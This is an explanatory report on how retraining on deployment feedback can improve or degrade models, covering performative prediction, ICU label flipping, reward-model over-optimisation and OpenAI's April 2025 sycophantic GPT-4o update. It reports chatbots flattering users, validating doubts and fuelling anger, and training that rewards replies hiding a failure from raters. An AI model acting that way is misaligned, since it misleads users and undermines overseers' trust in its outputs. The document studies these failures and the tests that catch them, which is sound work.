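Here θ is the model's parameters, ℓ is the loss, and D(θₜ) is the distribution of data that arises while version *t* is in use.

Suppose a model's only output is an estimate of the average outcome in a group, and the actual average is 10 plus *k* times the current estimate. The number *k* is positive if predictions help bring about the outcome and negative if they lead people to act to prevent it. Retraining with squared-error loss sets the new estimate to the average of the latest data, so each estimate is 10 plus *k* times the previous one.

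| Update | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1.2 | *k* = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 22 | 5 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 53.7 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 19.4 | 74.4 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 19.7 | 99.3 | 6.6 |
| In the end | settles at 20 | runs away | settles at 6.7 |

With *k* = 0.5, each update halves the estimate's distance from 20. Retraining would leave an estimate of 20 unchanged, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. With *k* = 1.2, each update raises the estimate by more than the one before. If the estimates were percentages, they would be close to 100% after five updates.

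For the general case, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data, the most that their distribution can shift when the parameters change by one unit.
- γ measures strong convexity, the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. A large γ means that the data clearly favour one model.
- β measures joint smoothness, the most that the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change by one unit.

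Each update then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, β and γ are equal, and in the example ε is the absolute value of *k*, so the condition is that *k* lies between −1 and 1.

Without these assumptions, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a convex but not strongly convex loss in which the estimate jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is. Retraining can also swing forever if people's behaviour changes abruptly at a threshold. In the earlier example of the risky drug, the score would alternate between 30 and 14 percent because a tiny change in the score near the doctors' threshold changes the admission rate by 16 points.

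*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the guarantee disappears if any of the three assumptions fails. A neural network's loss generally isn't strongly convex in its weights, so the theorem does not directly cover chatbots or coding agents. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) tries to avoid this problem by defining the problem in terms of a network's predictions instead of its weights. The theory also assumes that a given version of a model produces the same data whenever the developer deploys it, which is unlikely if clinicians are losing trust in an alert or a chatbot is gradually changing what its users want. The condition is therefore more useful for understanding what makes retraining unstable than as a test a developer could run.

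Keeping older data can steady the process. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that training on data from the last two versions can guarantee convergence in some cases where the latest data alone cannot. Suppose each estimate is 50 minus 1.2 times the last, starting from 30. With only the latest data, the next estimates are 14, 33, 10 and 38, and the swings keep growing. With equal amounts of data from the last two versions, the estimates after 14 are 24, 27, 19 and 22, and they settle near 23. Mixing would not make the estimates settle in the case where *k* = 1.2, because they all move in the same direction and older data only slow the rise.

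### A stable model can still be a bad one

A model is stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model. No other model would do better on that data, but a different model might do better on the data it would produce if deployed.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that under some conditions the stable model must be close to the best model. But in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) show that this guarantee can be too loose to be informative, and they construct a case in which retraining leads to the worst possible model.

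In one version of their example, the model has a single parameter θ, the data it produces have the value *z* = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θ*z*, where lower is better. If θ starts at 1, then *z* is 0.75 and the loss is −0.25. Retraining on those data changes θ to 0.75, which would lower the loss to −0.28 if the data stayed the same. But when the developer deploys the new model, *z* falls to 0.56 and the loss rises to −0.14. Each further update lowers the loss on the latest data but raises it after deployment, and θ approaches 0, the value with the highest loss after deployment. The convergence condition holds throughout, because ε (0.75) is less than γ/β (1).

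A stable model can be harmful even when its predictions are perfect. Suppose the outcome in the first example is deaths per 100 patients and *k* is 0.5. The model settles on a prediction of 20 deaths, and 20 patients die. If it had predicted no deaths, 10 would have died. The model causes half of the deaths, but its loss is zero because the loss measures only prediction error. The radiotherapy model that van Amsterdam and colleagues describe has the same flaw, and optimizing for accuracy would not correct it.

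### When false alarms become labels

Adam and colleagues simulated feedback in intensive care by changing a survivor's label to death with probability *p* after each false alarm. They mostly set *p* to 1, the worst case. They deliberately left out correct warnings that prevent deaths, which they regard as a separate problem that needs other methods. Each record had 48 measurements, and they trained the first model on records from 1996 to 1998.

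A hospital might choose the alert threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines the share of deaths the model predicts with the share of its alerts that are correct. On the ICU data, this gave a false positive rate of 0.19. A stricter threshold, with a rate of 0.09, had a lower F1 score at first but led to a higher average AUC after 2002. In the largest network, which was more vulnerable to bad labels, the stricter threshold eventually gave a higher F1 score too. Adam and colleagues recommend simulating several updates before deployment and choosing the threshold with the best average performance across them. If there are too few data for that, they suggest the lowest false positive rate that still gives clinically acceptable results.

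**Model capacity.** The team compared five models, from logistic regression to a network with four hidden layers. At a false positive rate of 0.1, size made no clear difference. At 0.2, logistic regression deteriorated much less than the deeper networks, which were flexible enough to fit the wrong labels. With clean labels, the largest network did better than logistic regression after a few years. Dropout (switching off random units during training) and weight decay (penalising large weights), both standard ways to limit overfitting, substantially reduced the deterioration.

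Lowering *p* represents clinicians catching some of the false alarms. These random corrections slowed the decline more than a stricter threshold did.

**Update schedule.** The paper gives the expected number of flipped labels as γN/(1 − γ), where γ is now the false positive rate and N is the number of new records with a negative label. Suppose a hospital has 5,000 original records and collects 10,000 new ones, 9,000 of them from patients who would survive with normal care. At a constant false positive rate of 0.2, 7,200 of those 9,000 keep their negative label, so the expected number of flipped labels is 0.2 × 7,200/0.8 = 1,800.

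| Training data | Records | Flipped labels | Share flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway, old data kept | 10,000 | 900 | 9% |
| At the end, old data kept | 15,000 | 1,800 | 12% |
| At the end, old data discarded | 10,000 | 1,800 | 18% |

A 12 percent share of flipped labels is worse than it sounds, because all the flipped labels are recorded deaths. If 500 of the original patients died, the final training set contains 3,300 recorded deaths, and 1,800 of them (55 percent) are false. The original data also protect the model less as new records accumulate. After 100,000 new records of the same kind, the flipped share would be 17 percent. The false positive rate would probably not stay constant. If it rose to 0.3 in the second half of the example, the final flipped share would be 15 percent instead of 12.

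The experimental results match the formula's prediction about old data. When the researchers kept all the data, it made no significant difference whether they updated the model every 500, 1,000 or 2,500 records. When they used a sliding window that dropped older records, frequent updates did noticeably more harm. They shuffled the ICU records for this test, which removed any real change in patients or treatment over the years. So the result doesn't show how often a hospital with changing patients should update its model.

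### Remedies for flipped labels

Adam and colleagues also compared ways to keep flipped labels from damaging the next version. They ranked the first four in this table on the ICU data with a false positive rate of 0.2:

| Remedy | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop every flagged patient | Removes all records that a false alarm could have changed | Best |
| Reweight records | Gives less weight to records that conflict with a clean validation set | Second, but slows learning when labels are clean |
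| Rescale predictions | Allows for a known rate of flipped labels during training | Third, and cheap to run |
| Drop low-confidence alarms | Removes flagged patients with borderline scores | Some benefit |
| Estimate each record's value | Tests whether the model does better without the record | Left out of the ranking, because it was slow and found flipped labels poorly |

The researchers recommend the rescaling method, which comes from economics. If the model estimates a true risk *f*, training compares the labels with 0.2 + 0.8*f*, because a fifth of the survivors should have flipped labels. For instance, when 60 percent of a group have recorded deaths, the model learns a risk of 50 percent. But the method treats every survivor as equally likely to have a flipped label, whereas in the simulation only patients above the alert threshold can have one. That mismatch may explain why the method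 did worse than dropping every flagged patient.

Finding the individual wrong labels was harder still. On a set of credit records, none of the methods tried did better than chance. Data-cleaning methods usually assume that errors are random, but these errors follow the model's own pattern, so a flipped label resembles what a model with the same tendencies would predict.

All these results depend on people acting on the predictions. In *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning*, Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024) describe such a loop as likely when people use a system's predictions often and follow them closely. In one outcome they derive, the model's measured errors shrink towards zero because the data increasingly consist of its own predictions. They tested the theory only on synthetic data.

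### Why the way a model answers matters

A model can amplify a bias in its data even if nobody acts on its predictions, as long as some of its outputs become training labels. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies this with an image tagger. Some people tag their photos by hand, others accept the tagger's suggestions, and the developer later trains a new tagger on both sets of tags.

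Suppose two-thirds of a set of photos show nurses and one-third show doctors, and the images give no clue which is which. The most accurate strategy is to tag everyone as a nurse, but the next training set then contains too many photos labeled as nurses. A tagger that labeled a random two-thirds of the photos "nurse" would be wrong more often but would keep the original proportions.

Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the bias in the model's outputs stays within a margin δ of the bias in its training data. If δ doesn't grow as the data accumulate, the total bias cannot exceed the original by more than δ multiplied by the ratio of all new labels to human labels. With δ at 1 percentage point, the limit is 2 points if people supply half of the new labels and 5 points if they supply a fifth. If only one label in 20 is independent of the model, the limit is 20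 points, which is too high to give much protection.

In the simplest experiment, half of the images showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share of images that the model labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.3 percentage points when the model supplied half of the new labels, and by 0.8 points when it supplied 80 percent. The model became slightly more biased, but its accuracy also improved by about 2 percent because the dataset was growing.

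Results were much worse on a harder task. For pictures of activities such as cooking, about 70 percent of the people in the data were women, but the first model labelled 90 percent as women. A δ of 20 points is too large to give a useful limit. After 16 rounds, the share labelled as women had reached 95 percent when the model supplied half of the new labels, and 97 percent when it supplied four-fifths. For activities where most of the people were men, the bias towards labelling people as men grew instead.

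The team also tested GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, using sampling, which chooses words roughly in proportion to their probability, and beam search, which searches for the most likely text overall. After 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks (a sign of repetitive text in this experiment) rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. Overfitting the model to its training data made beam search behave more like sampling and reduced its final average to 0.8. But overfitting also made the model far worse at predicting new text, so the result is more useful as a test of the theory than as a practical fix.

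A hospital wouldn't want a model to choose diagnoses at random, but it could store the model's probability in the record instead of a yes-or-no answer, which would preserve the proportions without affecting anyone's care. The theory also assumes that people's labels stay the same. If people learn the model's bias, as participants did in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, their labels do less to limit it.

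### Too much training on a reward model

A chatbot trained on a reward model can get worse without any feedback loop in the data. This happens through over-optimisation, when training keeps raising the reward model's score after the quality it should measure has begun to fall. Lambert's *Over Optimization* describes an early test in which researchers split a set of human preferences in half and trained a reward model on each half. Training a chatbot on the first reward model also raised its score on the second until about 150,000 training samples, after which gains on the first no longer carried over. The test can reveal quirks of one reward model but not a mistake that the human raters made in both halves.

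Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect more precisely in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by replacing the human raters with a "gold" reward model. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, trained a chatbot to score well on a proxy, and compared the proxy's scores with the gold model's. They tracked how far the chatbot had moved from its starting point using the KL divergence, which is zero if the old and new versions give every reply the same probability and grows as those probabilities diverge.

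For reinforcement learning, the gain in the gold score follows the formula *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and *a* and *b* depend on the reward model's size and data. With invented values of 1 for *a* and 0.4 for *b*, the gain peaks at a divergence of about 20, and by about 148 the chatbot is no better than when it started. Larger chatbots gained less from the training, and their gold scores peaked at about the same divergence. A penalty for moving away from the starting point, like the one Meta used in its heart training, did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence, so in this set-up it was no better than stopping earlier.

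Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. With GPT-4 judging the quality of replies, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found it in methods that train a chatbot directly on preferences. Correcting for the tendency to favour long replies did not eliminate it and might have made it worse.

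More feedback allows more training, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons in the feedback data and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds about log M, further training adds nothing and risks over-optimisation. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises log M from 9.2 to 13.8, which supports only 50 percent more divergence and about 22 percent more gain. The gain grows slowly because training on a reward model resembles picking the best of many candidates, and the best of a million is usually only a little better than the best of 10,000.

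Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation and held when they added random noise to the labels. But that noise did not consistently favor any kind of answer. If raters consistently prefer flattery, a million comparisons will measure that preference more precisely without bringing the reward model any closer to good advice.

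### New labels in every round

Developers can also collect new labels as the chatbot changes, so that the reward model is trained on the replies the chatbot now writes. Cursor uses on-policy data for a similar reason. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds. In each round, the latest chatbot wrote pairs of replies to 1,000 prompts, a gold model chose the better reply in each pair, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new chatbot.

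The new labels helped considerably. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence, as long as each round of training restarted from the original chatbot. Combining the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

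Continuing from the previous round's chatbot was riskier, because a chatbot that over-optimised in an early round did not recover later, even with new labels. Products whose developers keep adjusting the same weights may face the same risk. However, the chatbot in the experiment had only 410 million parameters, and larger reward models made over-optimisation milder.

New labels helped in this experiment but did harm in the intensive-care simulation because they came from different sources. Wolf and colleagues' gold model defined what counted as a good reply, so no reply could score well without being good, whereas in the intensive-care simulation the model's own mistakes became the labels.

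Human ratings fall somewhere between these two cases. A rating can correct a reward model that has misjudged what people like, but it can't correct a fault that the rater doesn't notice. Suppose a chatbot can write three kinds of reply, with these invented scores:

| Reply | Real value | Raters' average score | Reward model at first | Reward model after new ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and correct | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
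| Needlessly repetitive | −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Convincing but hides a failure | −2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

At first, training favours repetitive replies. Users dislike them, so new ratings correct the reward model, which now predicts the raters' scores perfectly. Training then favours replies that hide a failure, because raters don't notice the failure and score these replies highly. These replies are worse than the repetitive ones, so the update has degraded the model even though it fixed the fault users noticed.

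Whether repeated updating improves a model seems to depend on whether the new feedback penalises its errors. Version 12 of Meta's AI characters scored unusually well on a reward model but made people use the characters less, so new data from those users could have corrected the score. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, evaluators accepted about 65% of wrong answers after the model had trained on careful judgements. If the same people had then provided new labels, those wrong answers would have entered the next training set as correct. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, new feedback in every round did not stop the harmful behaviour because the simulated users kept rewarding it.

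It is less clear whether another round of training on users' hearts would have reduced or strengthened the Meta chatbot's habit of saying needless goodbyes. The result would have depended on whether puzzled users withheld hearts they would otherwise have given.

More ratings of the same kind won't reveal a hidden fault, but ratings collected later might, as they did in the shopping study by Liang and colleagues.

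### Conditions for improvement and decline

Most of the evidence comes from proofs and simulations, so it is a better guide to whether each condition improves or degrades a model than to how large the effect would be in a particular product.

| Condition | Likely effect of repeated updates | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions affect outcomes only weakly | The model settles, though not always on a good version | Proofs by Perdomo and colleagues and Miller and colleagues, under strict assumptions |
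| Predictions affect outcomes strongly, or people react abruptly at a threshold | The model may swing or run away | Mathematical counterexamples from Perdomo and colleagues |
| False alarms become labels, and people usually follow the model | Decline | Worst-case simulations by Adam and colleagues |
| The alert threshold gives few false positives | Slower decline | The same simulations |
| The model is large and the labels contain many errors | Faster decline, which dropout or weight decay can reduce | The same simulations |
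| The developer keeps earlier data | Usually slower decline, but less protection as bad labels accumulate | Simulations by Adam and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues |
| People independently supply many of the new labels | Limited growth in bias | Proof and experiments by Taori and Hashimoto |
| The model always gives its most likely answer when the data are ambiguous | Faster growth in bias | Experiments by Taori and Hashimoto on images and text |
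| Training continues for a long time on one reward model | Improvement, then decline | Experiments with gold models by Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues |
| New ratings cover faults that raters notice | Improvement that levels off | Experiments by Wolf and colleagues, with simulated raters who never err |
| New ratings miss a fault that raises approval | The fault becomes entrenched | Inference from Wen and colleagues' human evaluators and Williams and colleagues' simulated users |

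## Whether checks catch the shift before it does harm

OpenAI began releasing an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. Staff monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. This reduced the problem quickly because it did not require changing the model's weights. On Monday 28 April they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

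According to OpenAI, the update made ChatGPT not only flatter users but also validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company had checked the new version in several ways before releasing it to ChatGPT's users, who then numbered about 500 million a week.

### What each check showed

The offline tests generally looked good, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published principles for its models discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and false statements, but it used those results more to track progress than to block a release.

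The A/B test looked good too. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, engineers had made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. One of these, known internally as HH, did best in the A/B test. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to return each day.

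This result was weaker evidence than it seemed because the A/B test counted thumbs up and thumbs down, which training had also used as a reward signal. Meta's test of heart training had the same problem.

Only the hands-on testing gave a warning. OpenAI reports that some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The warning appears clearer in the newspaper's account, in which three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. According to both accounts, the company released the update because users reacted positively.

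So part of the failure was OpenAI's decision to trust the numbers over the people who had noticed something wrong. The programmer Simon Willison considers this the company's biggest miss. OpenAI has since promised that problems with a model's behaviour can block a release even when the A/B results are good. It also plans to let volunteers try some versions early, though they may be little help with sycophancy if those who sign up are the people who already like the product most.

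### How much of the shift came from ratings

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, and their relative weights determine which replies training reinforces. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

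An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Suppose the primary reward gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering reply 0.6, while the reward based on users' ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the model can also draw on stored notes about the user, its flattery is more convincing and the 0.9 rises to 1.0. The combined scores are:

| Weight of users' ratings | Stored notes | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
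|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | No | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | No | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | Yes | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | Yes | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The flattering reply comes out ahead of the candid one only when both changes are made. OpenAI often tests small adjustments separately before combining them, and it says each change in this update had looked beneficial. It also tests the combined model, but those tests would have revealed the problem only if one of them measured flattery.

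OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a similar internal finding that the teams had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Neither account describes training the same update with and without the added reward, which would settle the matter.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, a March update known as GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. If the thumbs reward was new in April, something else must have made GG sycophantic.

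That could still have been user feedback in another form. OpenAI's first statement describes thumbs up and thumbs down as a normal part of how it teaches its models, which is hard to reconcile with the later description of an additional reward. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a report that OpenAI had shown users millions of pairs of answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices.

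Lawsuits may eventually reveal more. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes complaints that eight US states filed on 14 October 2026. The states cite sycophancy in some of OpenAI's models as evidence that the company was manipulating users to increase engagement. These allegations don't establish what training caused. Florida filed a complaint in June alleging that OpenAI spent only one week on safety testing (summarised in Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*), but this refers to the original GPT-4o of May 2024.

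The episode is therefore good evidence that a company with several layers of testing can release a badly sycophantic model to everyone, but much weaker evidence about how much of the sycophancy came from users' ratings.

### Tests for sycophancy since the update

Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and OpenAI was working on its own before April 2025.

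*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release of GPT-5, quotes sycophancy results that OpenAI had published by August 2025. On stored messages chosen because they might provoke a bad reply, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophancy was 69 percent less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users.

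The offline score fell by 64 percent, so the two methods roughly agree. This suggests that a test on stored messages can predict results in real use, at least for a large change. Both methods could still miss the same cases if they define sycophancy similarly. The commentary also warns that training against obvious flattery may leave flattery that users don't notice, though it says this subtler sycophancy would still be a large improvement in the short term.

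OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes later tests, which compare the default ChatGPT models of 15 August and 3 October 2025 on new sets of conversations, including one on emotional reliance. The company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reports 65 to 80 percent fewer replies that fall short of its standards. Language models graded the replies, so the results depend on how well those models identify bad ones.

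Researchers from Stanford University and the charity Common Sense Media also judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But they found that it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation, a weakness that a test of single replies would not reveal.

OpenAI has continued to train on what users do. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router, which decides which model answers each message. OpenAI trains it continuously on how often users switch models, which replies they prefer, and measured correctness. Including correctness makes it harder for the router to score well by pleasing users, but only on questions with checkable answers.

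Business goals also put pressure on tests. Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. If a company sets such a goal, a test that leads to a less popular product will face the same pressure that the expert testers faced in April.

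### What each safeguard can detect

A sycophancy test would probably have caught the April update, but it would be useless against contaminated hospital data. The safeguards differ in which faults they can find:

| Safeguard | Fault it can catch or limit | Fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests independent of the trained signal | A known fault that users like, such as flattery | A fault nobody thought to test for |
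| Limit on the signal's weight | Approval that outweighs accuracy or safety | A fault that the other rewards don't penalise |
| Limit on drift from an earlier model | A large change in most replies | A large change for a few users |
| Results for each user group | Harm to a minority | Harm to a group nobody has identified |
| Delayed outcomes | Advice that pleases at first and fails later | False beliefs that users never discover |
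| Staged release and rollback | A fault that early users or staff notice | A fault that early users like |
| Holdout group | Outcomes that the model's predictions have changed | Flattery that users reward |

A test stays independent only as long as the developer doesn't train on it. If OpenAI rewarded a model for low scores on its sycophancy test, the test would become another proxy, and the model might learn to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the test detects. Filtering feedback with a judge model had a similar result in the simulated booking experiment. As a precaution, developers can write some tests after training has finished. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) identifies which of its alignment tests the company made this way. It also warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

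Limiting the weight of users' ratings works if the other rewards penalise the fault. In the example with candid and flattering replies, the primary reward is 0.2 higher for candid replies and users' ratings are 0.4 higher for flattering ones. Without stored notes, flattering replies therefore score higher overall once the ratings have more than a third of the total weight. To calculate that limit, a developer would have to measure how much each reward differs between candid and flattering replies, which requires a test for flattery. Even a low weight may not prevent a shift, as Meta's chatbot asked only about half as many follow-up questions when hearts had a weight of 0.1.

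Developers usually measure drift from an earlier model as an average over many prompts. If an update changes nothing for 98 percent of users but greatly changes the replies to the other 2 percent, with a KL divergence of 10, the average is only 0.2, and a limit of 1 would not stop the update. The choice of earlier model also matters. A limit on drift from GG would have kept HH close to a version that was already sycophantic. If each update is compared only with the last, small changes can add up, as in bio-creep.

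### Results for each group of users

An average can also hide a serious fault in a clinical model. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) gives a constructed example of a model that relies on a clinician's actions, such as ordering a test, as a sign of the patient's condition. This sign is more reliable in one group of patients than in another. The example measures error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better.

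If a sign is right 90 percent of the time in one group of patients and 60 percent in another, but the model assumes 75 percent for everyone, the model scores 0.1125 in the first group and 0.2625 in the second. Lower scores are better. With equal numbers of patients in each group, the overall score is about 0.19. This looks acceptable because predicting 50 percent for every patient would score 0.25, but in the second group the model does worse than that.

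The overall score also changes with the mix of patients, as the figures for Vanderbilt's suicide-risk model did. If the second group grew to 80 percent of the total, the score would rise to 0.23, even though the model's performance within each group stayed the same.

The people most at risk from a chatbot can be a very small share of its users. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. Suppose an update doubled the share of these users who received a harmful reply, from 10 to 20 percent. That would raise the share of all users who received one by only 0.007 percentage points, which an A/B test that reports an average would not detect.

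A test designed to detect the change would need about 200 of these users on each version for an 80 percent chance of success. Since they make up about 0.07 percent of all users, each version would need about 285,000 users in total. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by late 2025, so OpenAI could run such a test on a tiny fraction of them, but a small developer would not have enough users.

However, the company would have to know which users were at risk, and a live test would expose some of them to the worse version. Before the April update, OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not search conversations for signs of distress. Mental health professionals told the newspaper that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because research suggests 5 to 15 percent of people could be prone to delusional thinking.

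Developers can test a new version by replaying stored conversations to it, without exposing users to it. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports results of this general kind, based on challenging requests from real use and from people trying to provoke failures. But a stored conversation can't show how the user would have responded to the new reply, so gradual changes in what someone believes or wants are hard to find this way.

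### Waiting for later outcomes

In its first statement about the update, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help with advice that users come to regret, as in the shopping study. But the benefit depends on how the company measures satisfaction. HH, the sycophantic version, did better than the other candidates at bringing people back each day, so a developer that measured long-term satisfaction by return visits would have preferred it.

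Heavy use may not mean that a user is doing well. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often. But because frequent use can accompany poor outcomes, a company needs another measure of how users are doing, such as a survey of a random sample.

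Checking later outcomes also takes time. A survey one month after the April update would have reached users more than three weeks after OpenAI withdrew the update. The answers could improve the next update, but they could protect people from the current one only if the company delayed its release to most users for a month.

### Staged release and rollback

A staged release gives a new version to a small share of users and expands only if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI completed the April rollout in about a day, so it did most of its monitoring after everyone had the update.

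A slower release would have exposed fewer people, but it might also have taken longer to reveal the problem. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot over a weekend and one in 100,000 complains publicly about a fault. A full release would produce 1,000 complaints, which staff would almost certainly notice. A release to 1 percent of users would produce ten, which staff could easily overlook among other complaints. A small number of users had already received the update in the A/B test, and the results seemed to show that they liked it. The small early stages of a release therefore need their own tests for specific faults.

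The choice of early users also matters. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations and then, within days, to paying ChatGPT users. Organisations may find faults in the model's programming or security work, but they are less likely to see how it responds to requests for personal advice.

Rollback limits how long a fault lasts if the developer has a good version to return to. Reverting to a version before GG would have removed more of the sycophancy, but OpenAI didn't want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A company that combines many changes in one update can't undo one without undoing the others or training a new version.

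Withdrawing a model also becomes harder once people are attached to it. OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers because of a backlash. It retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. The Decoder cites a report that OpenAI officials had struggled to contain the model's potential for harm. The April update lasted only a few days, so few users had time to get used to it.

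Rolling back a model does not undo the effects of the faulty version. Users may keep beliefs that it encouraged, and their ratings stay in the logs. A developer can keep those ratings out of later training if it recorded which version produced each reply. In a hospital, the outcomes that the faulty model changed will still be in the data at the next update.

### How large a holdout group should be

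A hospital can avoid this problem by calculating no risk score for some patients, called a holdout group, and retraining the model only on them. These patients can still receive any treatment their doctors recommend. The group has to be large enough to produce an accurate model, but a larger group leaves more patients without a score.

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, write the total cost as:

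ℓ(*n*) = *k*₁*n* + *k*₂(*n*)(*N* − *n*)

Here *N* is the total number of patients and *n* is the number held out. The average cost is *k*₁ for a patient without a score and *k*₂(*n*) for one whose score comes from a model trained on the *n* held-out patients. As *n* grows, *k*₂ falls, but by less and less.

Suppose that a health service has 100,000 patients, that 3 percent of those without a score develop a serious complication, and that a perfect score would reduce this to 2 percent. Suppose also that errors in the model add 10/*n* to the risk, or 0.1 percentage points when *n* is 10,000. These invented figures give:

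| Patients held out | Complications among them | Risk for patients with the new score | Complications among those patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 3.00% | 2,970 | 3,000 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 2.50% | 2,450 | 2,510 |
| 5,000 | 150 | 2.20% | 2,090 | 2,240 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 2.10% | 1,890 | 2,190 |
| 20,000 | 600 | 2.05% | 1,640 | 2,240 |
| 50,000 | 1,500 | 2.02% | 1,010 | 2,510 |

The best size for the hold-out set is 10,000. Holding out only 1,000 would cause 810 more complications than that, while holding out 19,000 would cause only about 43 more. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also recommend erring on the large side.

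Whether the holdout is worthwhile depends on how accurate the hospital's old score still is. If the score has become less accurate and now leaves patients with a 2.4 percent risk, continuing to use it would mean 2,400 complications, so the holdout prevents 210. But if the score still keeps the risk at 2.15 percent, continuing to use it would mean only 2,150 complications, and the hospital would do better not to update the model.

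Large health systems can also hold out a smaller share of their patients. When a model's error falls in inverse proportion to the holdout size, as it does here, the best holdout size grows with the square root of the population. With 400,000 patients, it would be 20,000, or 5 percent. A hospital with 10,000 patients would have to hold out about 3,200, or nearly a third.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied their method to a score that doctors use to decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to lower their risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. For a population with about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, one version of the method gave a hold-out size of 10,271 women and the other gave 13,313. The expected numbers of cases were almost the same, at 8,172 and 8,164, so a developer doesn't need to find the exact best size. The team had no access to the original patient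 data and used synthetic records to estimate how accuracy improves with more patients.

One proof shows that when risks keep changing and the population is large enough, a holdout eventually costs less than either leaving the model fixed or retraining it on everyone. The proof assumes that the score's benefit depends directly on its accuracy.

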